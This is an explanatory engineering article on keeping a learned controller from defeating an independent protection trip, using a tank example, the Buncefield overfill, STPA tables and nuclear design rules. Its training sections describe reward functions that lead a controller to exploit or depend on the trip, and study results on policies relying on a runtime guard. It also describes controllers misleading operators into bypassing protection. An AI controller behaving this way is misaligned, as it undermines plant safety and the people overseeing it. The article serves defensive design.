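# Keeping a learned controller from overriding or interfering with an independent protection system

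## What a protection system does and what a learned controller must not do to it

In industrial engineering, a protection system is automatic equipment that brings a plant to a safe state when a measured quantity, such as level, pressure or temperature, passes a limit. Chemical works and nuclear reactors have both a protection system and a control system, which runs the process from minute to minute. Engineers have usually written the control program from a model of the process or from long-established formulas, but some have begun to train one on data or in simulation. A learned controller may run the process well, but nobody has written down what it will do in every situation. Before installing one, an engineer therefore needs to show non-interference, meaning that nothing the learned controller does can stop the protection system from doing its job.

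### The two layers

Both layers consist of sensors, logic and final elements (the valves, breakers and other devices that physically carry out commands). In the control layer, these form a loop that runs continuously. For example, a sensor measures the level in a tank, the logic compares it with a target, and a valve opens or closes slightly. The logic is often a PID controller, a formula that computes the correction from the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

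The protection layer takes no action most of the time. Its logic compares a reading with a fixed number, the trip setpoint. When the reading passes the setpoint, the logic commands a final element to act, for example by closing a feed valve or shutting down a reactor. Engineers call this action a trip. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, distinguishes trips from interlocks, which block a dangerous control action before it takes effect. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, recommends in its 2016 guide to reactor instrumentation that a trip, once begun, continue even if the reading falls back to normal, and that the equipment return to service only when an operator deliberately resets it. Many trips need no power because air pressure or a current holds the valve open against a spring, which closes it if the power fails.

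This layer is simple on purpose. An engineer can test a comparison between one reading and one number by raising the reading slowly through its whole range. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, explains that engineers can better analyse how simpler technology fails, which leaves fewer unknown types of failure. Where the logic is digital, the IAEA wants the same sequence of inputs to always produce the same outputs within a guaranteed maximum delay. The nuclear industry has been wary of using even ordinary digital equipment in this layer. For now, learned programs belong in the other layer. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a conference paper from the Norwegian research institute IFE, concludes that emergency shutdown does not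 seem ready for methods based on AI.

### A tank with a high-level trip

In this example, a tank has a cross-section of 10 m² and walls 5.0 m high. A controller keeps the level near a target well below the rim. A separate trip closes the inlet when its level instrument reads 4.5 m, and closing takes 20 s. Level instruments err by up to 0.1 m. The design basis, the set of events and rates of change that the trip has to handle, includes net inflows (inflow minus outflow) of up to 0.10 m³/s.

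In the worst case the instrument reads 0.1 m low, so the trip begins at a true level of 4.6 m. A net inflow of 0.10 m³/s over 10 m² raises the level by 0.01 m every second. Suppose, to be cautious, that this flow continues undiminished until the inlet is completely shut. The level then rises another 0.2 m, and the peak is

4.5 m + 0.1 m + (0.10 m³/s ÷ 10 m²) × 20 s = 4.8 m,

which is 0.2 m below the rim.

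The IAEA's guide names each step in this sum. The rim is the safety limit. The 4.6 m is an analytical limit, the highest true level at which the trip may begin under the safety analysis. The gap between the analytical limit and the setpoint is the allowance for instrument error, which has to cover drift over the years as well as the error at installation. If a periodic test finds that the setpoint has drifted past another limit, called the allowable value, engineers treat that channel as out of order.

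A setpoint of 4.0 m would add safety margin, but ordinary fluctuations would then set off the trip more often. Needless trips strain equipment and stop production, and the IAEA adds that they can erode confidence until operators disregard valid signals.

The calculation does not depend on why the level rose. The peak is still 4.8 m whether the cause was a bug in the control program, a failed pump or faulty training, provided that the net inflow stays within 0.10 m³/s and the trip works.

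### Demands and failures

A trip can fail because a sensor sticks or a valve jams. HSE says that actuators, which move the final elements, are often the least reliable part. Because the equipment is idle, such a fault can go unnoticed until the next test or until the trip is needed.

A demand occurs when the plant reaches a state in which the protection system must act. For the tank, this is any rise of the level to the trip setpoint. HSE calls operation low-demand when demands occur no more than once a year. Reliability in low-demand operation is measured by the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the protection system does not work when a demand occurs. This probability depends on how often faults arise and how often someone tests for them. The international standard IEC 61508 divides it into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs).

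| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | fewer than 1 in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | fewer than 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

Adding a second trip gives its full benefit to these odds only if the two fail independently. If each fails once in 100 demands, independent trips would both fail once in 10,000. If a single fault in a shared power supply also disables both once in 1,000 demands, the pair fails about eleven times in 10,000, about ten of them because of the power supply. A fault or event that disables two supposedly independent things is called a common-cause failure. According to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, its predecessor asked reactor manufacturers in early 1969 to search their designs for such failures.

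A fault shared by the control and protection layers is especially bad because it can create the demand and remove the protection at once. If the tank's controller and its trip shared one level sensor, and the sensor stuck at 3 m while the target was 3.5 m, the controller would keep filling the tank and the trip would never act. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group concerned with the standard, puts common-cause failure first among its reasons for keeping the two systems separate, though it also reports that integrated designs are increasingly common.

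### Why train a controller at all

A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation, not from explicit design. Much of the research uses reinforcement learning, in which the program tries commands, a reward function scores the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the program towards commands that score higher.

Learned controllers are most attractive where older methods do badly. Bye cites a case from the chemical industry, presented at an NRC conference in 2024, in which engineers trained a machine-learning agent to control the level of a tank because a classic PID controller was inadequate. He says the trained agent worked perfectly. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) recommends learning directly from process data for plants that physics and chemistry describe poorly. For well-understood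 plants, it favours limiting the learned program to choosing the targets. It also reports a persistent gap between success in simulation and use in industry, and considers that much research is still needed before these methods can guarantee that a plant stays within hard limits.

Training can itself be hazardous. Reinforcement learning typically needs a lot of random exploration, particularly early on, and *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026) warns that on a real process this may upset stability or endanger the plant. The paper's solution is to build a conventional controller's structure into the training. Training in simulation avoids the danger, but the resulting controller has learned only from a model of the process.

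### Why specification and testing fall short

With conventional software, engineers write down what the program should do for every input and then check that it does so. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, explains why neither step works for a trained program. If engineers could state the right output for every input, they could probably program it directly, without training. In practice the requirements stay at a high level (for the tank, typically "keep the level steady and save energy"), and the training data becomes the real specification. Reviewers also cannot trace a design intention to the part of the trained program that fulfils it, which is how they normally find mistakes before testing starts.

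Engineers therefore have to rely more on testing, which can establish only a little, partly because there are too many input combinations to test. A controller with two inputs, each with 100 distinguishable values, has 10,000 combinations, which a computer can run through in moments. With ten such inputs there are 10²⁰, which would take about three million years at a million tests a second. A PID controller with many possible readings does not need exhaustive testing because its formula is smooth, so an engineer who knows its output at two nearby points knows roughly what happens between them. Adelard objects that a trained model's outputs are often a poorly behaved function of its inputs, with odd results between the test points, so passing a test proves little about neighbouring cases.

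Learned systems are also hard to repair. Retraining one to fix an error can change any of its behaviour, even where it is unrelated to the error, so the tests have to be repeated. Some systems continue to learn after installation. To justify using one of these, an engineer would have to show that every future version is safe, which Adelard thinks is infeasible in most cases.

Bye is more hopeful. He notes that machine-learning algorithms, to a certain extent, give the same output for the same input, and he thinks engineers can test and trust a controller with limited inputs and outputs. He is probably right about a program that reads one level and moves one valve, at least if its output does not depend on a long history of readings. But controllers that simple seldom need machine learning. The three regulators doubt that testing alone can give any significant assurance for most AI systems,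 and they state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. Even Bye relies on back-up safety systems to handle the consequences of failure, so that the safety claim can rest on conventional equipment.

### The four claims

If the safety claim rests on the protection system, the engineer has to show that the controller cannot undermine it, and regulators ask for an argument to that effect. Adelard remarks that a random number generator behind suitable limits would be just as safe as a learned controller behind the same limits. Adelard means this as a caution, since limits alone give no reason to prefer the learned controller to a conventional one. The comparison is also a useful test of what engineers can settle by construction. If the plant would remain protected with a random number generator in the controller's place, the safety argument does not depend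 on the controller's training. Non-interference comprises four claims, and the test gives different results for them.

A trip must take priority over the learned controller's commands. If the controller commands the tank's inlet to open while the trip commands it to close, the inlet must close. The IAEA requires that protection systems be able to override unsafe control actions, and that a protection command have priority wherever both systems can operate the same device. The physical design can enforce this priority. For example, when the trip works by cutting off the air that holds a valve open, no signal from the controller can restore the air, and an engineer can confirm this from the drawings and a test.

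The controller cannot disable or degrade the protection system. Disabling it would include raising the trip setpoint or switching on a bypass, which maintenance crews use to disable protection deliberately and, normally, temporarily. Degrading it would include slowing it. The IAEA warns that extra processing or communication load can slow a badly designed digital system. If the tank's trip took 40 s instead of 20 s, the level would rise 0.4 m after the trip began and just reach the rim. The system's construction also establishes this claim, to the extent that the controller has no path to the protection equipment. Where the two share a computer, a network or a power supply, the engineer has to analyse what can pass between them, and some probability of common-cause failure always remains.

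The controller must not push the plant outside the design basis. It could do so through its ordinary authority over the process, without any connection to the trip. Under the IAEA's guide, a control system failure should not create conditions worse than the safety analysis assumed, and designers should consider several wrong actions at once. If the tank's pipework physically cannot deliver a net inflow above 0.10 m³/s, even with the outlet shut, no combination of commands can exceed that rate. Otherwise, someone has to work through the combinations to see whether any could.

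The design also assumes a certain rate of demands on the protection system, and the way the system is built does much less to guarantee that rate. HSE wants control systems whose failures do not place demands on the protection system at a rate its designers had not anticipated. The three regulators give an example in which the AI controls nothing. It recommends less maintenance on a reactor's turbine, and the turbine then trips more often for no good reason, causing reactor trips and undue demand on the reactor's protection system. A random number generator in the controller's place would obviously cause too many demands, so the engineer needs an estimate of how the actual controller behaves.

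The learned controller must not mislead the people who operate the plant. Adelard notes that an AI component unable to trip anything can still affect safety through operators who read its output. For example, the controller's screen might show a level of 3.9 m while the trip's instrument shows 4.4 m. An operator who has watched the controller perform well for a year may decide that the trip's instrument is faulty and bypass it. Engineers can provide part of the defence by having the protection system show operators its own measured values and the state of each trip function, as the IAEA recommends. Whether operators believe those values is a matter for human-reliability analysis. HSE's typical figure, for a well-designed system, is one failure in ten when an operator must take the correct action. The three regulators add that people who trust an AI system completely may stop monitoring it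 and so no longer be an effective backup.

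## How a controller can defeat a trip without being connected to it

A trip that cannot receive signals from the controller still depends on an accurate level reading, a level that rises slowly enough for the trip's valve to stop the rise, and staff who maintain the trip and leave it switched on. A controller can disrupt any of these through the process it runs or the screen that operators read. A learned controller trained alongside a simulated trip may also come to use the trip as an ordinary control action.

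### One reading for both systems

If the controller and the trip share a level transmitter that sticks below the controller's target, the controller overfills the tank and the trip can't detect it. The tank can overflow even if the transmitter sticks exactly at the target of 3.5 m, because the controller computes an error of zero and leaves the valves where they are. If the outflow then falls by 0.01 m³/s, the level rises by 1 mm every second and reaches the rim 25 minutes later. The trip's logic and valve still work, but neither system responds because the transmitter is still sending 3.5 m to both.

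If the shared level transmitter sticks, a learned controller might do better than a PID controller. If it also receives the flows in and out, it may close the feed because those flows no longer match a steady level. It might equally do something unexpected, since its training may never have included a perfectly constant reading. Either way, the trip cannot detect the rising level unless it has its own level sensor. A shared feed valve has the same weakness as a shared transmitter, because neither system can stop the filling if the valve jams open.

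### A rise too fast for the trip

Now give the tank a second feed line, which can add 0.20 m³/s, and let the learned controller operate both. In its training data a customer draws off a large volume every morning at six, so it has learned to open both feeds shortly beforehand. One morning the customer cancels and the outlet stays shut. The net inflow is 0.30 m³/s, three times the design basis, and the peak is

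4.5 m + 0.1 m + (0.30 m³/s ÷ 10 m²) × 20 s = 5.2 m.

The tank walls end at 5.0 m, so about 2 m³ spills over the top even if the trip acts at its setpoint and closes both feeds in the specified 20 s. A technician who tested the trip afterwards would find nothing wrong with it. If the trip closes only the original feed, the second feed keeps filling the tank and the spill continues.

Neither feed would cause a spill by itself. In the worst case, the level peaks at 4.8 m with only the first feed open and at 5.0 m, exactly at the rim, with only the second. An engineer who tried the controller's commands one at a time would therefore miss the problem, so limits have to apply to combinations of commands.

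### Too many trips

A controller that lets the level swing widely, or holds it close to 4.5 m, will often set off the trip. Each trip slams a valve shut against the flow, which wears the valve, and each demand is another chance for the trip to fail.

Frequent trips also give staff a reason to tamper with the protection. Raising the setpoint from 4.5 m to 4.7 m would prevent many stoppages, but the worst-case peak would then be 5.0 m, which leaves no margin. A bypass would remove the protection. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion to its earlier study for the British nuclear regulator, warns that an AI system with no safety role can still stress operators or other plant systems if it fails frequently. Adelard wants the argument for non-interference to cover undue stress on the safety system, but gives no measurements of the effect.

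### Alarms and advice that mislead

Wrong advice can tempt an operator to bypass a working trip, and it can also lead a technician to miscalibrate one during routine maintenance. Suppose the controller's software estimates the level from the flows and reports that the trip's instrument reads 0.3 m too high. The instrument is right, and the estimate is wrong because a flow meter has drifted. If a technician adjusts the instrument to match the estimate, the trip will begin at a true level of up to 4.9 m, and the worst-case peak will be 5.1 m.

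The software that gave this advice cannot move any valve. Adelard rates risk by autonomy and places advisory systems near the bottom of its scale, except those that could mislead operators about critical operations. It is most concerned about outputs that are plausible but wrong, because nobody may notice them until they start to harm other plant systems. An error of 0.3 m is of this kind, whereas the technician would have checked the software if it had estimated 30 m.

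A missing alarm can also mislead operators. If they fill a tank until an alarm sounds, and a learned alarm filter has suppressed that alarm as a nuisance, they have no reason to stop.

### The Buncefield overfill

Operators waited for alarms at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, England. A storage tank there overflowed and exploded in December 2005. No learned program was involved. Supervisors oversaw the filling using an automatic gauge, and a separate high-level switch served as the trip. The official account is *Buncefield* (2011), by the Competent Authority, which consists of HSE and the Environment Agency acting as joint regulators of major hazards.

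A pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 at 18:50 on Saturday 10 December. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, and the display showed a constant level while the tank went on filling. The gauge's three alarms all used the frozen reading, so none could sound. The independent switch should then have closed the pipeline valves. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but the contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and did not fit it. After a test, the unlocked lever could stay in, or drop into, a position that disabled the switch.

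Petrol was spilling from the roof vents by 05:37 and formed a vapour cloud about 360 m across. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by 06:01, when someone pressed the fire alarm. The alarm started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The fire burned for five days. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, reports that 43 people had minor injuries and about 2,000 were evacuated. Nobody died, probably because few people were on site so early on a Sunday.

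The gauge and the switch were separate devices with separate faults, but they shared a maintenance contractor and the same management. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle. According to the Competent Authority, the unreliable gauge made the site depend more on the switch, but staff frequently left the switch inoperable, which made the site depend more on the gauge. Managers never examined the two weaknesses together.

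There were other indirect routes too. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 m³ an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. When storage space was short, the supervisors sometimes let levels rise past the gauge's highest alarm. In 2004 the site had kept Tank 912 in use for nearly three months after learning that its previous switch did not work, and a neighbouring tank had run without a switch for at least nine months. People under pressure to keep a plant running will evidently tolerate missing protection, whatever kind of controller they have.

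The investigation board wanted tanks to have automatic shutdown "fully independent of the tank gauging system", according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield board demands major safety changes*. Separate equipment is necessary but not enough. Tank 912 already had a separate switch, but a routine test could leave it disabled, so the board's recommendations also cover maintenance and testing.

### Policies that lean on the trip

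Training can unintentionally produce a controller that depends on the trip. Suppose the reward function rewards the volume stored in the tank and has no penalty for a trip. The highest scores then come from holding the level just below 4.5 m, where ordinary fluctuations cause trips. If the simulator also includes a trip that always works, no simulated run ends in a spill, and the quickest way to fill the tank is to open the feed fully and let the trip close it. A controller trained this way may never learn to close the feed itself, in which case the real tank would overflow the first time the trip failed.

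A reward function made up mainly of penalties can have a similar result. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, point out that if rewards are mostly negative, a program might learn the fastest way to end the run. For the tank, if the simulation gave a penalty for every second away from the target and stopped at each trip, tripping at once could give the smallest total penalty.

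Hamilton and colleagues also measured how often learned programs come to depend on a safeguard. They trained 880 programs in simulation, most with a runtime guard, a conventional component that checks each command and replaces unsafe ones, and then tested them with the guard on and off. In a two-dimensional spacecraft docking task, one group trained with a guard succeeded in 92% of attempts with it on and 34% with it off. When the researchers penalised each intervention during training, the figures were 73% and 46%, a smaller gap but a lower success rate with the guard on. In the three-dimensional version, the penalised programs performed about equally well with the guard on (89%) and off (92%). On a simple pendulum, neither group showed any dependence.

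Hamilton and colleagues found that programs sometimes learn to depend on the guard. Within a group, the random numbers used in training could decide whether a program did. An engineer therefore cannot rule out dependence by inspecting the reward function, and has to test the particular controller. For the tank, the engineer would run the controller in simulation with the trip removed and count how often the level passes 4.5 m.

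Some researchers consider it useful for a controller to rely on a safeguard. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that control in simulation was worse without the guard and its penalty, and describes the guard as a safety floor that the policy (the trained rule for choosing commands) can exploit. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a guard can lead to the best policy possible within the safe limits. It also cites earlier work in which policies that did not account for a guard repeatedly attempted unsafe actions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise favours training a robot with the guard it will have in use, so that the robot learns to avoid unnecessary corrections.

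These arguments are reasonable for a guard that can correct a command at every step, but they do not apply to a trip. The 2025 proof assumes a guard that prevents every violation and interferes as little as possible, whereas a SIL 1 trip may fail as often as once in ten demands and stops production each time it works. It is better to include the trip in the simulation, penalise the controller heavily for every use, and let the trip fail in some runs. Without it, the controller would learn nothing about the plant's behaviour around a trip.

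### Finding the routes by hazard analysis

Many methods of hazard analysis start with the components that might fail, so they help little with the two-feed spill, in which no component fails. Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, instead identify which commands would be dangerous and in what circumstances.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. For the tank, the hazards are a level above 5.0 m and a trip that cannot stop a rise in time. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what commands what, and what information comes back. It should include the operators, who can bypass the trip, and the training algorithm, which shapes the controller. For each command, the analyst asks whether a hazard could follow if it is missing, wrong, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or too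 short. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives this list.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) fully describes an unsafe control action by its source, the command, the type of error, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. One entry for the tank would be: "The learned controller opens the second feed while the first is open and the outlet is shut, so the level rises faster than the trip can stop it." The analyst then writes a constraint that rules the action out. The table applies this method to the tank.

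| Source and action | Unsafe when | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Controller keeps a feed open | Its level reading has stuck below the true level | The trip has its own level instrument |
| Controller opens the second feed | The first feed is open and the outlet is shut | Combined commands never give a net inflow above 0.10 m³/s |
| Controller closes the feed | It does so too late, and the trip ends a routine fill | The controller starts closing the feed before its reading reaches 4.1 m |
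| Controller displays an estimated level | The estimate is wrong and the trip's instrument is right | Nobody adjusts or bypasses the trip on the strength of the estimate alone |
| Trip closes the feeds | It closes only one of them | The trip closes every line into the tank |
| Operator bypasses the trip | The tank is filling | Both feeds stay shut during a bypass |
| Training algorithm scores a run | A run with a trip scores better than one without | Each simulated trip costs more than it can gain |

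The figure of 4.1 m is 4.5 m less three allowances. The trip's instrument may read 0.1 m high, so the trip can act at a true level of 4.4 m. If the controller's own valve also takes 20 s to close, the level may rise 0.2 m in that time. The controller's instrument may also read 0.1 m low.

Finally, the analyst asks why each unsafe action might happen. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives the two categories of cause from the standard STPA handbook. Either the controller issues an unsafe command, or the plant does not properly carry out the command it receives. The tank's controller might open both feeds because its training data contained no cancelled withdrawals, which is a reason to add some. Or it might command the feed to close at the right moment, but a valve worn by frequent trips sticks open.

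Only one of the seven constraints, the 4.1 m rule, depends entirely on how the trained program behaves. The rest depend largely on equipment, procedures or the training set-up, which supports Adelard's advice to analyse the whole system before the AI component. A variant of the same approach, called CAST, is used to analyse past accidents. In a CAST study of Buncefield, the risk consultancy DNV GL (2016) examined how reports of defects should have reached the operations manager, who did not know how often the gauge had stuck. An analysis of only the sensors and valves would have omitted this reporting route.

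STPA is harder to complete for a learned controller than for a conventional one. An analyst can list dangerous commands without knowing how the controller works, but usually has to read its logic to explain why it might issue them. A neural network has little readable logic because its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of trained numbers.

### Published analyses of learned controllers

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, applied STPA to a planned flight test in which a neural network would steer an aircraft into formation behind a piloted one. A runtime guard would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. The backups were a set of safety trips that would switch off the experimental system and a human pilot who could take over at any time. These layers resemble those of an industrial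 plant, and the researchers believed theirs was the first STPA of a neural network behind a guard. They did the analysis before the system was built, so it could produce design requirements but could not reveal behaviors that a particular network had learned in training.

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) ran experiments to find a trained controller's unsafe actions. The controller flew a simulated delivery drone through a forest. They divided the mission into phases, tested the obstacle-avoidance phase in increasing wind, and used the recorded flight paths to explain the failures. The drone got past a single tree in every run in still air, in 95% of runs at a wind speed of 4.5 m/s, in 55% at 9 m/s and in 40% at 18 m/s. It got past a cluster of three trees in still air in 90% of runs. The main fault was that the controller corrected the drone's path by the wrong amount.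 Its corrections were too weak near the cluster, and in the 9 m/s wind they were sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong.

The analysis also found that even in still air, where every flight counted as a success, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 m. Senczyszyn and colleagues still conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles resemble those in training. This seems too generous, because the drone had broken one of the analysis's own safety constraints in the easiest conditions, and the baseline came from only 20 flights. A drone that failed one flight in ten would still complete 20 in a row about 12% of the time.

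Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss rare cases, cannot guarantee a complete list of hazards, and depends on an accurate simulation. They changed the training to correct the faults but did not report whether the changes worked. Their analysis also includes no separate protection system, so it could not have detected a controller that shared a sensor with one or had learned to rely on it.

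## Separate equipment and priority for the trip command

The most direct way to keep the tank's learned controller from interfering with the trip is to give the trip its own equipment, from the level sensor to the valve. Where the two share a device, usually the valve, the wiring has to give the trip's command priority. Both practices long predate machine learning. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC expect separation, redundancy and diversity (doing the same job with different technology) to still apply to systems that contain AI.

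### From the sensor to the valve

Many level transmitters measure pressure through a narrow pipe connected to the tank wall. If the controller's transmitter and the trip's transmitter share that pipe, sediment can block it and freeze both readings, even though the drawings show two separate instruments. So the trip's transmitter needs its own connection to the tank, and ideally a different measuring principle, such as a float or radar.

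The transmitter sends its reading to the trip logic as an electric current, commonly 4 mA for an empty tank and 20 mA for a full one. On a scale of 0 to 5.0 m, the setpoint of 4.5 m corresponds to 18.4 mA. The logic that compares the reading with the setpoint needs its own hardware in its own cabinet. Its cables should take a different route from the controller's, so that one fire cannot burn through both, and its power should come from a different supply.

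If the trip has its own valve in series with the controller's, liquid flows only when both are open, so the pipework itself gives the trip priority. The trip can also close the controller's valve as a second way to stop the flow, but this fails when that valve caused the demand on the trip, for example by jamming open and overfilling the tank. Designers are often tempted to share one valve because a second is expensive. The extra valve also causes more unwanted stoppages, because the flow stops when either valve closes by mistake. The tank's second feed line needs the same arrangement.

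Operators benefit from seeing the trip's reading, and the controller may too. Engineers can send it over an optical fibre with a light source at the protection end and only a detector at the control end, so no command or electrical fault can travel back. NRC's *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), a draft guide, repeats the regulator's view that one-way hardware is an acceptable way to close the electronic path into safety equipment. The learned controller still needs its own transmitter, because if it relied on the trip's reading alone, the two systems would again share a sensor.

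### Wiring that trips when it breaks

Many trips work by removing power, an arrangement called de-energise-to-trip. In normal operation, the tank's trip logic holds a contact closed, which sends current to a solenoid, a small electrically operated air valve. While it has current, the solenoid lets compressed air hold the feed valve open against a spring. When the reading reaches 18.4 mA, the logic opens the contact, the solenoid vents the air and the spring closes the feed valve. A cut cable, a blown fuse or a burst air line also causes the feed valve to close.

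The US regulation General Design Criterion 23 requires a reactor's protection system to go to a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses its connections, power or air supply. NRC's *Instrumentation and Controls* summarises this criterion in evaluating a proposed reactor.

The logic should also trip when the level transmitter's current is clearly below 4 mA, because a broken cable delivers 0 mA, which simple logic would read as an empty tank.

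Some faults still disable the trip without any sign. A solenoid can stick in its energised position, or a damaged cable can touch a live wire that keeps the solenoid energised. A transmitter frozen at 3.5 m sends a valid 15.2 mA signal. Only a test or a comparison with another instrument will reveal such faults.

De-energise-to-trip also requires a valve position that is always safe. The reactor in the NRC evaluation, a small boiling-water design called the BWRX-300, has three isolation condensers that remove heat after a shutdown. If a pipe in one of them breaks, valves have to isolate that condenser, but isolating all three would stop the cooling. The designers therefore made these valves stay in position when power fails. They also gave one of the three condensers different control hardware and software, so that a single fault cannot isolate them all.

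### Which command wins

Suppose the tank has a single feed valve that both systems operate. The controller sets the air pressure that positions the valve, and the trip's solenoid sits between that air and the valve's actuator. The valve can open only if the controller supplies air and the solenoid has current.

The trip also needs a latch, which is a relay or similar device that keeps the valve shut after the level has fallen. Without one, if the controller's own transmitter stuck at a low reading, the controller would keep commanding the valve to open, and the valve would reopen as soon as the trip's reading dropped below 4.5 m. With a steady outflow of 0.05 m³/s, the trip would activate about once a minute.

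The latch follows these rules, in this order:

1. If the trip's reading is 4.5 m or more, the latch sets.
2. If the reading is lower and someone presses the reset button, the latch clears.
3. Otherwise the latch stays as it was.

While the latch is set, the solenoid has no current and the valve is closed. While the latch is clear, the valve follows the controller.

| Controller's command | Trip's reading | Latch before | Reset pressed | Latch after | Valve |
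|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Below 4.5 m | Clear | Yes or no | Clear | Closed |
| Open | Below 4.5 m | Clear | Yes or no | Clear | Open |
| Open or close | 4.5 m or more | Set or clear | Yes or no | Set | Closed |
| Open or close | Below 4.5 m | Set | No | Set | Closed |
| Close | Below 4.5 m | Set | Yes | Clear | Closed |
| Open | Below 4.5 m | Set | Yes | Clear | Open |

The full table has 16 cases. The controller commands "open" in eight of them, but the valve opens in only three, and the trip's reading is below the setpoint in all three.

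As the last row shows, if the controller is still commanding "open" when someone presses reset, the valve opens at once, perhaps before anyone has found out why the level rose. The operator should switch the controller to manual and set its output to "close" before pressing reset. A reset button that jams, or that someone tapes down, would clear the latch every time the reading fell, so the circuit should respond only to a fresh press.

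The learned controller must have no way to reset the latch. NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls* (2007), interim guidance known as DI&C-ISG-04, allows a reset from outside the safety equipment only if that equipment can itself determine that the protective action has achieved its purpose. If the decision requires an operator's judgement, the guidance rules out an outside reset, because nothing would prevent an accidental or inappropriate one. Someone has to judge why the tank overfilled, so the reset button should be wired directly to the trip.

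### When the priority device fails

In the single-valve arrangement, the solenoid determines which command reaches the valve. If its coil burns out, the valve closes and production stops. If it sticks in the energised position, the controller still controls the valve and the trip cannot close it, however good the trip's transmitter and logic are. A partly blocked vent would make the valve close more slowly, and a closing time of 40 s is enough for the level to reach the rim.

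A second solenoid helps, but the designer has to choose how to connect it. If either solenoid can vent the air, the trip still works if one sticks, but a burnt-out coil in either will stop the plant. If venting requires both, the plant keeps running when one coil burns out and technicians can test each solenoid during operation, but a single stuck solenoid blocks the trip.

In the BWRX-300, most hydraulic units drive two control rods into the reactor. Each unit has two solenoids, and both must lose power for air to vent. According to the NRC, the design compensates with additional valves that can vent the same air by another path, and with electric motors that drive the rods in within minutes even if a hydraulic unit has failed.

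Many nuclear plants use an electronic priority module, which receives commands from several systems and passes on the one with the highest rank. A design error would be present in every copy of the module, so adding copies would not protect against it. The 2007 guidance therefore calls for testing every possible combination of inputs and, if the module has a memory, every possible sequence of inputs. A technician could test the tank's 16 cases in an afternoon. A module with 20 on-off inputs has about a million combinations, which automatic equipment can still test, but the number of sequences quickly becomes too large. The NRC lets applicants omit some sequences if they can justify it.

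The guidance also covers modules that combine the main digital system's commands with those of a backup. These modules should not run in software that could fail together with the main system, since the same fault would then disable the backup too.

Exhaustive testing can show that the design is correct, but an individual unit may still fail later. The best defence against this is a second valve in series, operated by its own solenoid.

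### What the rules require

General Design Criterion 24 sets the basic US rule for reactors. If any one control component fails, or any one protection component that the control system also uses, the remaining equipment must still meet all the protection system's requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. The criterion also limits connections between the two systems so that "safety is not significantly impaired".

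This permits some sharing, but makes it expensive. Suppose the tank's trip had three transmitters and acted when any two read high, and the controller used one of the three. If the shared transmitter stuck low, the controller would overfill the tank, and the trip would fail if either of the other two transmitters also failed to read high. A fourth transmitter would restore the redundancy.

IEEE 603, the American engineering standard for reactor safety systems, is more specific. Its independence clause, 5.6, requires the safety system to keep working despite failures in other systems and their consequences. It also classes any equipment that serves both safety and non-safety functions as safety equipment. The control-interaction clause, 6.3, covers a single event that makes the control system create a need for protective action and also disables the channels meant to respond, such as a blockage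 in a pipe shared by two level transmitters. The designer must provide either channels that the event cannot affect or other equipment that detects the event and limits the damage. US regulations incorporate the 1991 edition, and NRC (2025) proposed in December 2025 to add the 2018 edition.

DI&C-ISG-04 applies these principles to digital equipment. A safety command that sends a device to its safe state outranks every other command, and nothing outside the safety equipment may interrupt the action before it is complete. The safety equipment must itself prevent outside signals from blocking or delaying the safety function, whatever goes wrong elsewhere. Programming the learned controller to stop sending "open" after a trip would therefore not meet this requirement. Faults in non-safety equipment do not count as the single failure that a protection system has to tolerate, so the trip must still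 work when a controller fault occurs together with one failure in the protection system. NRC has since closed the interim guidance and moved its contents into Regulatory Guide 1.152, revised in July 2023.

A chemical plant with a tank like this one would normally follow IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for protection systems. Unless the owner builds the control system to that standard too, the two systems must be separate and independent enough that the control system cannot compromise the protection. If a device's failure would upset the control system and so create a demand on the trip, the standard allows control and protection to share that device only after an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. This applies to a shared level transmitter. IEC 61511 is more flexible than the nuclear rules, but no accepted method can quantify how often an AI component fails,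 so an owner could hardly qualify a learned controller as safety equipment, and separation is the only practical choice.

### The BWRX-300

The BWRX-300, a reactor designed by GE Vernova Hitachi, shows how a current design applies these rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority has applied to build one at Clinch River. The NRC's evaluation covers a preliminary design, and much of it restates the applicant's description. It mentions no learned controller, but a learned controller that regulated the reactor's power or water level would belong in what the design calls defence line 2.

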